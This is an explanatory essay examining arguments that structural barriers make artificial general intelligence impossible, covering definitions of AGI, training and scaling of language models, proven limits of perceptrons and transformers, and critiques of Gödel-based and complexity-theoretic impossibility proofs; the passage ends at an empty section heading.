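# Whether structural barriers keep artificial general intelligence from engaging with reality

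## The claim and the systems it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. Most of the public debate is about when they will succeed and what would happen then, but some philosophers, biologists and computer scientists argue that the companies must fail because present AI systems, or computers of any kind, can never deal with the real world as people do. They are claiming that there is a structural barrier, a limit that follows from the nature of a class of systems and that more data, computing power or training of the same kind cannot remove.

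Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the bluntest recent version of the claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, calling AGI "mathematically impossible". They argue that computers can only run models, and that no obtainable mathematical model can capture complex systems such as people and their surroundings. They describe the thesis as "modal and universal", meaning it covers every machine anyone will ever build. They are materialists and appeal to nothing outside physics. They grant that today's systems are useful to programmers who check the output carefully, and that poor results on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) would not prove their case.

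Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind are much less certain, in either direction. In *From AGI to ASI*, they write mainly about what might follow AGI, artificial superintelligence, which they define as systems that outperform large organisations of human experts. They list seven possible bottlenecks, from a shortage of training data to deliberate political slowdown, and call how much each matters an open research question. Most of these concern the step beyond AGI, but one is the possibility that large neural networks cannot reach AGI at all. They agree with the sceptics in part, reporting a fairly broad consensus that the current approach will not produce AGI without additions. They differ from Landgrebe and Smith over whether any additions could be enough.

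Not every sceptic rules out AGI entirely. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks it extremely unlikely within the current algorithmic framework, however large the models become. But in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he predicts that if anyone does create AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

### What would count as AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions of AGI and concluded that a usable one should describe what a system can do, not how it does it. They require a machine to learn new skills, but not to think as people do, be conscious or have a body. Their scale rates a system by the breadth of its abilities and by how well it performs compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the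 median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean this level, which is a little less demanding than "nearly all tasks".

Other definitions keep the emphasis on performance and change the yardstick. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard and borrow the test batteries that psychologists use on people, with ten abilities worth ten per cent each. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent in all, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Both got nothing for storing new long-term memories. (Both models are old by now, so the profile is more instructive than the totals.)

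The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The systems qualified only under the performance-based family. They did not qualify under three others, and the economic family gave no result without evidence that they had replaced workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is not a measurement, but it illustrates well why new results so rarely settle the dispute.

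Jaeger's definition is further away than any of these. He counts the ability to set one's own goals as one of the marks of general intelligence, and he attributes it to all living things but to no algorithm.

Suppose a firm hands its tax department over to an AI system. The system reads new legislation, files returns, queries invoices and learns an unfamiliar accounting package in an afternoon, all about as well as a good accountant, and it could do nearly every other desk job equally well. It has never started anything without being instructed to. This system is AGI by the performance standard of Morris and colleagues, so a barrier to AGI in their sense must show up as work that a system cannot do. It is not AGI by Jaeger's standard, whatever its test scores, because its goals came from outside. A barrier in Jaeger's sense could therefore be real even if AI systems replaced accountants.

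This is harder to see because engineers also use the word "agency", but for something less demanding. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a 2026 study, a system has agency when it pursues assigned goals without step-by-step instructions, acts on its environment without a human go-between, and adapts to the unforeseen. Jaeger would object to this definition because the goals are assigned.

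*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says an AI system that fails to qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car could still be a national security concern.

### Doing a task and understanding it

The disagreement over definitions rests on an older one about whether machines can think. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing that question with another: whether a person exchanging written messages could tell a machine from a human being. Thirty years later, John Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and is a mind. Jaeger's term "mimicry" belongs to this dispute. He accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks but denies that they think or understand while doing so.

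Suppose a program reads chest X-rays and writes reports as accurate as a radiologist's. A philosopher may say that it understands nothing about lungs. If the reports stay accurate on rare diseases, bad films and unusual patients, the philosopher may be right, and this may matter a good deal for what we think minds are, but it sets no limit on what the program can do. But if understanding is what lets the radiologist notice that the film shows a child while the name on it belongs to a man of seventy, then a program without understanding will eventually make a mistake that she would not. This second version is an argument about AGI in the performance sense, and it depends on a link between missing understanding and a predictable failure, which sceptics do not always supply.

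The performance view also has a weakness, because a system can pass a test in a way that will not work elsewhere, for instance if the questions were in its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that strength in one cannot hide weakness in another. Morris and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that research into the inner workings of networks might one day let researchers measure processes as well as results.

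Consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the system, is a separate question. Morris and colleagues leave it out of their definition, partly because scientists have no agreed way of detecting it in a machine. Jaeger argues that without agency there is no cognition, and so no consciousness. He treats the lack of consciousness as a consequence, so his case against AGI does not depend on it. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, does use consciousness as a premise. He has argued that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts without "an experiencing agent" to connect symbols with physical reality. Anyone who rejects that premise can reject the argument, but accepting it still leaves the question of what experience contributes that a sensor and an experiment do not.

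### How developers make and use a current system

A present-day system is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), give the network a passage, and have it assign a probability to every token that might come next. After "she put the kettle on and made a pot of", the token for "tea" should get a high probability. The text itself contains the right token, so nobody has to label the answers. An automatic procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. Repeating this across the whole body of text produces a large language model (LLM).

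Predicting the next word is trivial for common phrases. It is harder in the middle of a chemistry textbook, where a network that has captured some regularities of chemistry will do better than one that has captured only regularities of English. One of the main disputes is how much of the subject a network acquires by learning to predict words.

Language models can now take pictures and recordings as input as well as text, so their name is partly historical. Software cuts a picture or recording into small pieces and turns each into a list of numbers, which the network processes much as it does words. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored zero out of ten for both vision and hearing, while GPT-5 scored four for vision and six for hearing.

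Developers call this first stage pretraining. They then train the system on examples of instructions carried out well, and after that they use reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and something checks the outcome, perhaps by running the program. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning therefore trains the system to produce attempts that work, whereas pretraining trains it to match what people wrote. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year these later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in their use of computing power.

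Some of the sceptical literature describes an earlier kind of system. Jaeger, writing in 2023, describes an LLM as a program that finds correlations in large datasets to complete phrases. Landgrebe and Smith, writing in 2026, still call supervised learning, which fits a model to given examples, the tool that generates all LLMs. Neither description covers reinforcement learning. That omission does not refute them. People still choose the tasks and the checks in reinforcement learning, so Jaeger's complaint about borrowed goals still applies. But an argument that relies on the system having only ever imitated text needs to be revised.

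Developers normally freeze a system's parameters when training ends. Whatever a user tells the system afterwards stays in its context, the text it can process at one time, and doesn't change the parameters. This is why GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. Developers work around this by letting the system save notes and retrieve documents, but learning that continues after release remains an open problem.

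In use, a system usually writes out a long stretch of intermediate reasoning before it answers. It can also call on tools such as web search, a calculator or a program that runs code. An agent, in the engineers' sense, is a model inside a loop:

1. A controlling program gives the model a goal and a list of tools.
2. The model produces a command, and the program carries it out.
3. The program adds the result to the context, whether that is a web page, an error message or a photograph.
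4. The model produces the next command, and so on until it reports that the job is done.

The controlling program may also split the job and pass the parts to further copies of the model. Such loops can now handle large projects. Genewein and colleagues cite, among other cases, the translation of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also say current models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive settings. The error message is the important part of the loop for the question of contact with the world, because it depends on what the system did and not on what somebody once wrote.

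### What scaling means

Scaling is the strategy of improving AI systems mainly by using larger networks, more data and more computing power. Developers like it because its results have been fairly predictable. They train a series of small models, measure how the errors shrink as computing power grows, and extend the curve to a model not yet built. Genewein and colleagues find these forecasts highly predictive over a limited range, though the pattern broke in some cases. By their figures, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade.

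Developers can put the extra computing power into more reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. They can also use it when the system is running, by letting it reason for longer or try many answers and pick one. According to Genewein and colleagues, the gains from longer reasoning level off fairly soon in today's models.

Hardly anyone in this debate claims that a bigger network and more text will be enough. Most expect scaling to continue while researchers add missing parts, such as a lasting memory. The DeepMind group therefore already accepts what a sceptic shows by arguing that gains from pretraining alone will run out.

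### Five kinds of contact with the world

The phrase "engagement with reality" is too vague to argue about. It covers at least five abilities that people use every day.

Someone who says "pass me that cup" is referring to one particular cup, and the listener reaches for it. A child models things when she sees the cup at the edge of the table and the cat about to jump, expects a crash, and moves the cup. A cook tells what matters when he hears a faint hiss from the stove over the radio and the neighbours' arguing, and turns round at once. A driver who has always kept to the left has to cope with change when she hires a car in France. The fifth ability, forming and testing new concepts, is rarer but still part of everyday life. A home baker whose loaves fail only on some days uses it when he comes up with the idea that his starter gets "tired", then feeds one jar and neglects another to test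 the idea.

A person or program can have some of the five without the others. A weather program models the atmosphere far better than any farmer does, but it doesn't distinguish the field where the hay is lying from any other. A tourist on her first day in Tokyo knows that the last train is what matters to her, but she can't predict when it leaves.

The arguments are likewise independent. Jaeger argues that algorithms have no referents in the outside world, while Landgrebe and Smith base their case on change. Either argument could be wrong without weakening the other. This gives the sceptic one advantage, since a single ability that general intelligence needs and machines cannot have would be enough to rule out AGI. But a sceptic who has lost the argument over reference still has to make the case about change separately.

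## What a structural barrier has to look like

AI systems fail at many things, but most of these failures are not structural barriers. For example, GPT-4 failed its vision tests completely, but GPT-5 did not. Calling GPT-4's failure structural would have been correct for models that take in only text, but wrong for language models in general. A list of failures can't show which ones will last. That requires an argument that meets certain conditions.

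### Conditions on the argument

A sceptic has to name the class of systems the argument covers and say which changes would take a system out of that class. For example, a language model with frozen parameters and no tools cannot know whether it is raining in Leeds, because its training text does not include today's weather. This limit is real, but a developer can remove it by adding a web search or a rain sensor in Leeds. So a sceptic who talks about "neural networks" or "algorithms" needs to say whether the failure would remain if developers added memory, tools, sensors and learning that continues in use.

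The failure must also follow from the nature of the class. One check is to imagine the same system a thousand times larger and trained on every relevant example anyone could collect. If the argument no longer works, it was about size or data. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) claims that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale" because they are "static function approximators" that cannot restructure themselves. The claim has the right form for a barrier, since it applies at any scale. The description fits a frozen network well, but it fits less well when the network runs in a loop that keeps notes and runs programs, and it would be false of a network whose parameters kept changing during use. The claim therefore depends heavily on which networks count as "current".

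Many arguments against machines also apply to people. Neither a doctor nor a program that reads scans can deduce the future from a finite number of observations. If the doctor can do her job without such deduction, the sceptic has to say what she has that the program must lack. And if a computer could simulate a brain closely enough, any limit claimed for all computers would apply to brains too.

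A barrier should also block something an observer could check. If it blocks only understanding or consciousness, the sceptic should say so, as Jaeger largely does. It must not block what machines already do. Programs already write working software, so an argument that implies they can't contains a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet.

### One method, all learning, all computation

Barrier claims differ greatly in scope. The narrowest are about one training method and its kind of network, such as a transformer that learns to predict text. Others are about all learning from data, and the widest are about all computation, including hand-written programs. If pretraining alone stops producing gains, that counts against one method, and developers can add reinforcement learning. This would not help if the problem were learning from data itself, because a system that learns from its own attempts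 still has only a finite record of them. Landgrebe and Smith make the widest kind of claim, which implies that no change of method could help.

Mathematicians have proved limits on both computation and learning. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The No Free Lunch theorems show that all learning methods perform equally well when their performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected the limits they thought relevant to AI. They concluded that the limits on deduction rule out complete guarantees of security, and that some theorems are too specific, or rest on too many hidden assumptions, to apply widely.

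These general theorems are hard to escape, but they mostly rule out only perfection. No program can detect every endless loop, but one can still catch most of those that programmers write. The No Free Lunch result no longer applies when problems share some structure, as real ones do. People are not perfect either, so ruling out perfection gives no reason to expect machines to do worse than people. Some recent proposals, such as the Ingenia theorem about learning and the Infinite Choice Barrier about algorithms, are meant to rule out human-level competence.

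### A barrier one layer deep

The simplest real barrier in the history of neural networks concerns a single threshold unit. Frank Rosenblatt published the first model of one, the perceptron, in 1957. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and training can change only w₁, w₂ and b.

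Consider a staircase light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom, wired so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or. For the unit to follow it, the total has to be negative in the two cases where the light is off, and zero or more in the two where it is on:

| Bottom switch (x₁) | Top switch (x₂) | Light | What the unit must satisfy |
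|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | b < 0 |
| 0 | 1 | on | w₂ + b ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | on | w₁ + b ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 1 | off | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

Adding the two "off" inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, while adding the two "on" inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. Both cannot be true, so no choice of weights works. The unit will get at least one of the four possible examples wrong, regardless of how it is trained or how much data is used.

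Two more units between the inputs and the output, known as a hidden layer, remove the problem:

1. Unit h₁ outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0, which happens only when the bottom switch is up and the top one is down.
2. Unit h₂ outputs 1 if x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 ≥ 0, which happens only in the opposite case.
3. The output unit turns the light on if h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0.

When the switches match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, the last total is −0.5, and the light stays off. When the switches differ, one of the hidden units outputs 1, the total is 0.5, and the light comes on. The output unit now receives the same input for "both down" and "both up", so it can group them together, which it could not do before.

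This is standard course material. In *CS7015 (Deep Learning)*, Khapra notes after the contradiction that a network of perceptrons can handle such data, although a single one cannot. *Breaking Through*, a chapter from another university course, extends the result to parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string of any length is odd. Even a single unit can compute exclusive-or if it is given a third input, the product of the other two (weights of 1, 1 and −2 with a constant of −0.5 will do). The barrier therefore applied to one unit with those two inputs, and could be removed by adding more units or a suitable input.

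### A transformer that answers at once

The transformer is a more serious case than a single threshold unit, which is clearly not a general intelligence. It is the critical component of essentially all large language models in use (Kolaitis and Sengupta 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes all the lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions through a mechanism called attention, then updates its list. All positions do this at the same time, which makes training at massive scale practical. But a longer input adds only parallel calculations, not layers, so the number of steps that can each depend on the one before stays the same.

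Suppose a coin lies under one of five cups, and the task is to work out where it ends up from a list of a thousand swaps. A person follows the coin one swap at a time. A parallel method could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about ten rounds. A million swaps would take about twenty. Nobody knows a method in which the number of rounds stays fixed however long the list gets, and the standard conjecture is that none exists.

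Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this kind of intuition into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that a transformer that answers straight after reading its input can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the yes-or-no questions that can be answered by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length and the longest path from input to output stays the same length. More exactly, the class is logspace-uniform TC⁰, which means that one program with very little memory can generate the right circuit for every input length. The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, and that the transformer's feedforward parts need only modest memory.

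The limits of such a transformer are partly conjectural. TC⁰ lies inside P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether the two classes differ as an open question. If they do, the transformer cannot solve every system of linear equations, or decide for every grammar and every string whether the grammar generates the string. The theorem is also asymptotic. It limits the transformer only on long enough inputs and doesn't specify how long, so a particular model might handle a hundred swaps perfectly.

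Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. They called this a potential inherent weakness of scaling, since developers depend on parallelism to train very large models. In 2022 their result was a good candidate for a structural barrier, because it identified a class of models and derived a limit that held at any size. But they acknowledged that their proof did not cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

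Present systems do that when they write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought. In the coin problem, the model can write down the coin's position after every swap, so each new step needs only the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input's length. If it grows only as the logarithm of the length, the model gains little and stays within the problems that a computer can solve in logarithmic memory. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can do anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including following the coin. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

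In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. A transformer has no tape, so it writes a log of every step. To find the symbol under the machine's reading head, it adds up the head's past movements to get its current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote. The construction uses an idealised form of attention, which weights some positions equally and ignores the rest, and a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation step. Kolaitis and Sengupta also list a 2026 proof that a transformer with softmax attention, the kind widely used in practice, can imitate any Turing machine if given unlimited steps.

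These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the theory to trained models a central challenge. There is some experimental support, though. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, especially for transformers with few layers. One of the tasks was combining permutations, which is the coin problem in mathematical form.

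Some limit remains however many steps a developer allows. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that allowing even slightly more steps makes new problems solvable. If n is the length of the input, a transformer that may take about n^1.01 steps can solve problems that no transformer can solve in about n steps. This limit doesn't separate machines from people, because a similar theorem about running time applies to ordinary computers, and a person working by hand for a limited time is hardly better off.

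The single unit and the one-shot transformer both had proven limits that more data could not remove. Developers overcame them by changing the kind of device, adding a layer to the first and letting the second write out intermediate steps. This gives sceptics some support, because building bigger versions of the same device would not have worked. But neither theorem gave any reason to think that the modified device would fail as well. To rule out AGI, a sceptic has to show that every plausible modification would fail, either one at a time or with a proof that covers them all. Scaling could have lifted the transformer's limit if it meant longer reasoning, but not if it meant only larger networks.

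### Twenty-three constraints

Most claims about what AI lacks are not theorems, and many sceptics name several missing ingredients. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, lists twenty-three "structural constraints" drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, began with thirty candidates and merged those that overlapped. Each constraint had to be something any general intelligence would need, with support from at least two independent fields. Bakshi took some ideas from science fiction but does not count it as evidence. Bakshi examines six in depth (italicised below) and treats the rest as candidates.

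| Cluster | Constraints | One of the gaps Bakshi sees |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | Representational granularity, attentional resource, *causal reasoning*, curiosity | The system learns what occurs together, not what an intervention would change |
| Identity and continuity | Continuity of identity, self-model, semantic stability | Developers can copy or reset the system |
| Learning and knowledge | Narrative reasoning, error correction, layered learning, *cultural transmission* | Training happens once and does not build up over a lifetime |
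| Social systems | Social intelligence, structured disagreement | The system has read about social life but has no place in it |
| Institutional systems | *Institutional intelligence*, interpretation, systemic coherence | The system is a tool of institutions, not a participant |
| Economics and evolution | Evolutionary dynamics, *incentive compatibility* | The system cannot model the incentives of others who have private information |
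| Human foundations | *Embodiment*, emotion and valuation, intrinsic goal formation | Goals come from outside |
| Environment and context | *Symbol grounding*, time horizon | Words connect with other words, not with things |

The central claim is that these constraints are "mutually non-reducible", an idea Bakshi takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor argued in 1974 that sciences such as economics do not reduce to physics, because the same economic thing can take endlessly many physical forms. Money, for example, can be a coin, a banknote or an entry in a bank's database, and no physical description covers all money and nothing else. Bakshi admits to extending the argument by analogy. The paper mostly relies on a weaker claim, that even a complete account of one constraint would not explain another. An agent with an ideal body, for instance, might still have none of the knowledge that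 a culture builds up over generations. Bakshi infers that no single advance in design, and no amount of scaling alone, can produce AGI.

This doesn't follow, because large-scale training could improve several abilities even if no theory reduces them to one another. A year in Madrid, for example, will probably improve both a student's vocabulary and her accent, though an explanation of one does not explain the other. Fodor's premise that the same higher-level ability can exist in many different materials even partly supports the other side, since silicon may be one of those materials.

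Unlike many sceptics, Bakshi offers tests. Bakshi predicts that progress in grounding will not carry over to causal reasoning, and would count this prediction as refuted if scores on the two had a rank correlation above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models tested within the same year. Bakshi also predicts that no single innovation will bring significant gains on three constraints at two or more levels of description. Refuting that would require a published comparison with at least three models from earlier generations, reviewed by two independent groups.

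These predictions are about whether abilities improve together, not whether any of them is out of reach. Both could come true even as engineers met the constraints one by one. Another prediction is that systems trained with incentive-compatible objectives will coordinate better with other agents than comparable systems trained without them. This comes close to describing a way to meet one of the constraints.

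The evidence on transfer is mixed. Bakshi cites 2026 work by Hu and colleagues, who found that gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining often vanished outside the training domain. This is a problem for anyone who expects one method to improve everything. Bakshi also writes that advances in language models have not produced advances in controlling bodies, yet describes robot systems built on networks pretrained on text and pictures from the internet. Those systems also needed robot data, but some of what the networks had learned from the internet clearly carried over.

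The paper's main illustration is a pair of puzzle tests that measure how well a system picks up an unfamiliar rule. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. On its successor, ARC-AGI-2, released the following March, models of the same kind scored between single digits and roughly 20 per cent, and the best entry in the 2025 competition reached about 24 per cent. Bakshi takes this as evidence that computing power produces high test scores without supplying the underlying ability. However, leading systems also scored in single digits on ARC-AGI-1 for five years before o3, so a low score soon after a test's release is weak evidence of a permanent limit, and the paper includes no scores from after 2025.

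Bakshi describes the constraints as requirements that someone might meet, and does not argue that AGI is impossible. Bakshi leaves open whether continuous error correction is a structural matter or an engineering problem, and whether persistent memory could supply continuity of identity. Bakshi also grants that neural networks may yet overcome their limitation in causal reasoning, and accepts that the strong claim about embodiment, that a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent, goes beyond the evidence.

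Some of the entries would not be barriers to AGI in the performance sense even if no machine ever satisfied them. The entry on evolutionary dynamics concerns where human robustness came from, but a system could be robust for some other reason. Bakshi concedes that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system has a self-model, so the absence of one predicts no particular failure. Institutional intelligence is partly a matter of legal standing. An AI system cannot now serve as a judge whose rulings bind later courts, and neither can a brilliant fourteen-year-old. A legislature could change that for either of them without making them more intelligent.

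## Proofs from the limits of computation and learning

Bakshi's constraints are requirements that someone might one day meet. A few sceptics go further and claim there is a mathematical proof that no computer can have general intelligence, or that nobody can produce it by training on data. If such a proof were valid and its assumptions held for real machines, no later invention could get round it.

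### Gödel's theorem

The oldest argument of this sort starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It is about formal systems, which are fixed lists of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. Suppose such a system can express ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, so that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to write down a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true but that the system cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument at book length. It runs roughly as follows:

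1. Suppose that everything a mathematician can prove is also what some machine can prove, and call the machine's formal system F.
2. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. She can therefore do something that F cannot, so she is not that machine.

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can usually prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the statements she would accept as proven never contradict each other. Lucas and Penrose assume this about human mathematicians but don't show it, and history gives reason to doubt it. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, built a system on axioms that seemed plainly true to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from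 them. A mathematician who doesn't know that she is consistent can't establish G any more than F can. The theorem also doesn't limit what a machine can assert if the machine sometimes makes mistakes, as people do, because such a machine isn't a consistent system.

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that Penrose's position often amounts to suggesting that human thought may be a kind of computation that no Turing machine can carry out. That is a conjecture about physics and the brain, and Gödel's theorem gives it little support.

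### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so on their account a program that behaves like a person must exist. They claim to prove that nobody can find it by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects examples of what people do in various situations and wants a program that does likewise. They write each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour as a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might show in situation s. The examples come from a distribution D, which fixes how often each pairing of situation and behaviour turns up. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some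 limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score of a program that picks behaviours at random, so ε(n) is the margin by which Ingenia's program has to beat chance. This margin can be tiny, because it only has to be at least 1/n^d, for some fixed d, once n is large. If situations are 10,000 bits long, d is 2 and one of two behaviours is right, a program passes with a score of 50.000001 per cent. The method that finds the program may also fail nearly every time, as long as its chance of success stays above a similar threshold. Ingenia gets data free of errors and bias, and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

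The proof goes through a second, rather artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example pairs a string x of n bits with a single bit y. The solver knows that one of two things is true and has to find out which. Either some fast program no longer than k predicts y from x every time, or no such program is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With n at 10,000 and δ at a half, the excess over one half is 1/2^100, which is negligible in practice.

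Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge family of scheduling, routing and puzzle problems for which no one has found any. The problem is hard even though its two cases are very far apart, because a perfect program can exist without leaving any trace that an observer could spot, much as a good cipher looks like random letters to anyone without the key.

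Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose a method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, so that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give M the strings x as "situations" and the bits y as "behaviours".
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

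If a perfect program exists, at least one run of M will almost certainly produce a program that does better than chance. If none exists, no run will. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules this out, given the common but unproven assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even with random guessing. Under that assumption, no such M exists, a conclusion van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia theorem.

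They conclude from the theorem that any system engineers produce in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. Building language, reasoning and perception separately wouldn't help, because if engineers could build and join the parts quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

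The second step is flawed because M was supposed to learn what people do, but the reduction gives it strings and bits that may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour extremely well and still be useless on those inputs.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) traces the problem to the use of D for both the distribution of human behaviour, in the informal account, and any distribution that a fast program can sample from, in the proof. If Ingenia only has to cope with human behaviour, the reduction fails. If she has to cope with every distribution that a fast program can sample from, the theorem holds, but it only shows that some simple rules are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

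He also shows that the argument would apply equally to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because nothing in the mathematics is specific to human behaviour. It would then prove that no machine can learn to recognise what is in the photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones by their average brightness.

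Van Rooij and colleagues present their theorem as a lower bound, arguing that real engineers have worse data than Ingenia and so face a harder task. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways but harder in another, by requiring a method that works on all distributions. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that such a method cannot rely on. If the situations are chess positions, for example, people nearly always make legal moves.

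Language models are hard to reconcile with the theorem as van Rooij and colleagues interpret it. A passage of text is a situation and the word a person wrote next is a behaviour, and models trained on such pairs predict that word far better than random guessing would. The theorem is about what happens as situations grow without limit, so it is compatible with success at any particular length, but it also gives no reason to expect failure at the lengths people deal with. Van Rooij and colleagues say that apparent likeness to people disappears under rigorous testing, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Careful tests do find large differences between models and people. But on their reading the theorem rules out performance even slightly above chance, and a model that writes a grammatical sentence does much better than that.

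Children are also a problem for the proof, since they learn to behave like people from a modest number of examples. The natural explanation is that a child starts with a brain that suits the task. The machine learning equivalent is inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. The networks that first did well on ImageNet applied the same small detectors at every position in a picture, which suits object recognition because a cat can appear anywhere in a picture. Guerzhoy acknowledges that the published proof's error lies elsewhere. But anyone repairing the proof would have to show that no inductive bias suits human behaviour, or that nobody could find one that does.

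He considers one possible repair, looking for some human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms produce output that nobody can predict from examples. A person might encrypt messages with a secret list of random numbers, and no amount of data would teach a machine to produce the same encrypted text without the list. This is hardly a gap in the machine's intelligence, because another person couldn't do it without the list either. If the person works on paper and the data include her intermediate steps, the learning problem may become much easier.

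Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. He grants that researchers may never find good inductive biases for AGI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

In his later paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from human origins. If people are physical organisms, a physical process on Earth produced beings with human language. If producing such beings is intractable, either the standard assumptions about hard problems are false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is evidence against the view that nothing could produce human-level language in reasonable time. It is weaker against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not copy a dataset of human behaviour and had far more time than any company has.

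Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original article. No one seems to have repaired the proof, and van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have answered his objection directly. Van Rooij and Guest have continued to cite the theorem as established. In 2026 they published *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, on the risks of using AI in their field, and Radboud University quoted van Rooij as saying that researchers cannot treat AI "as if it's a cheat code".

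### Hard cases and ordinary ones

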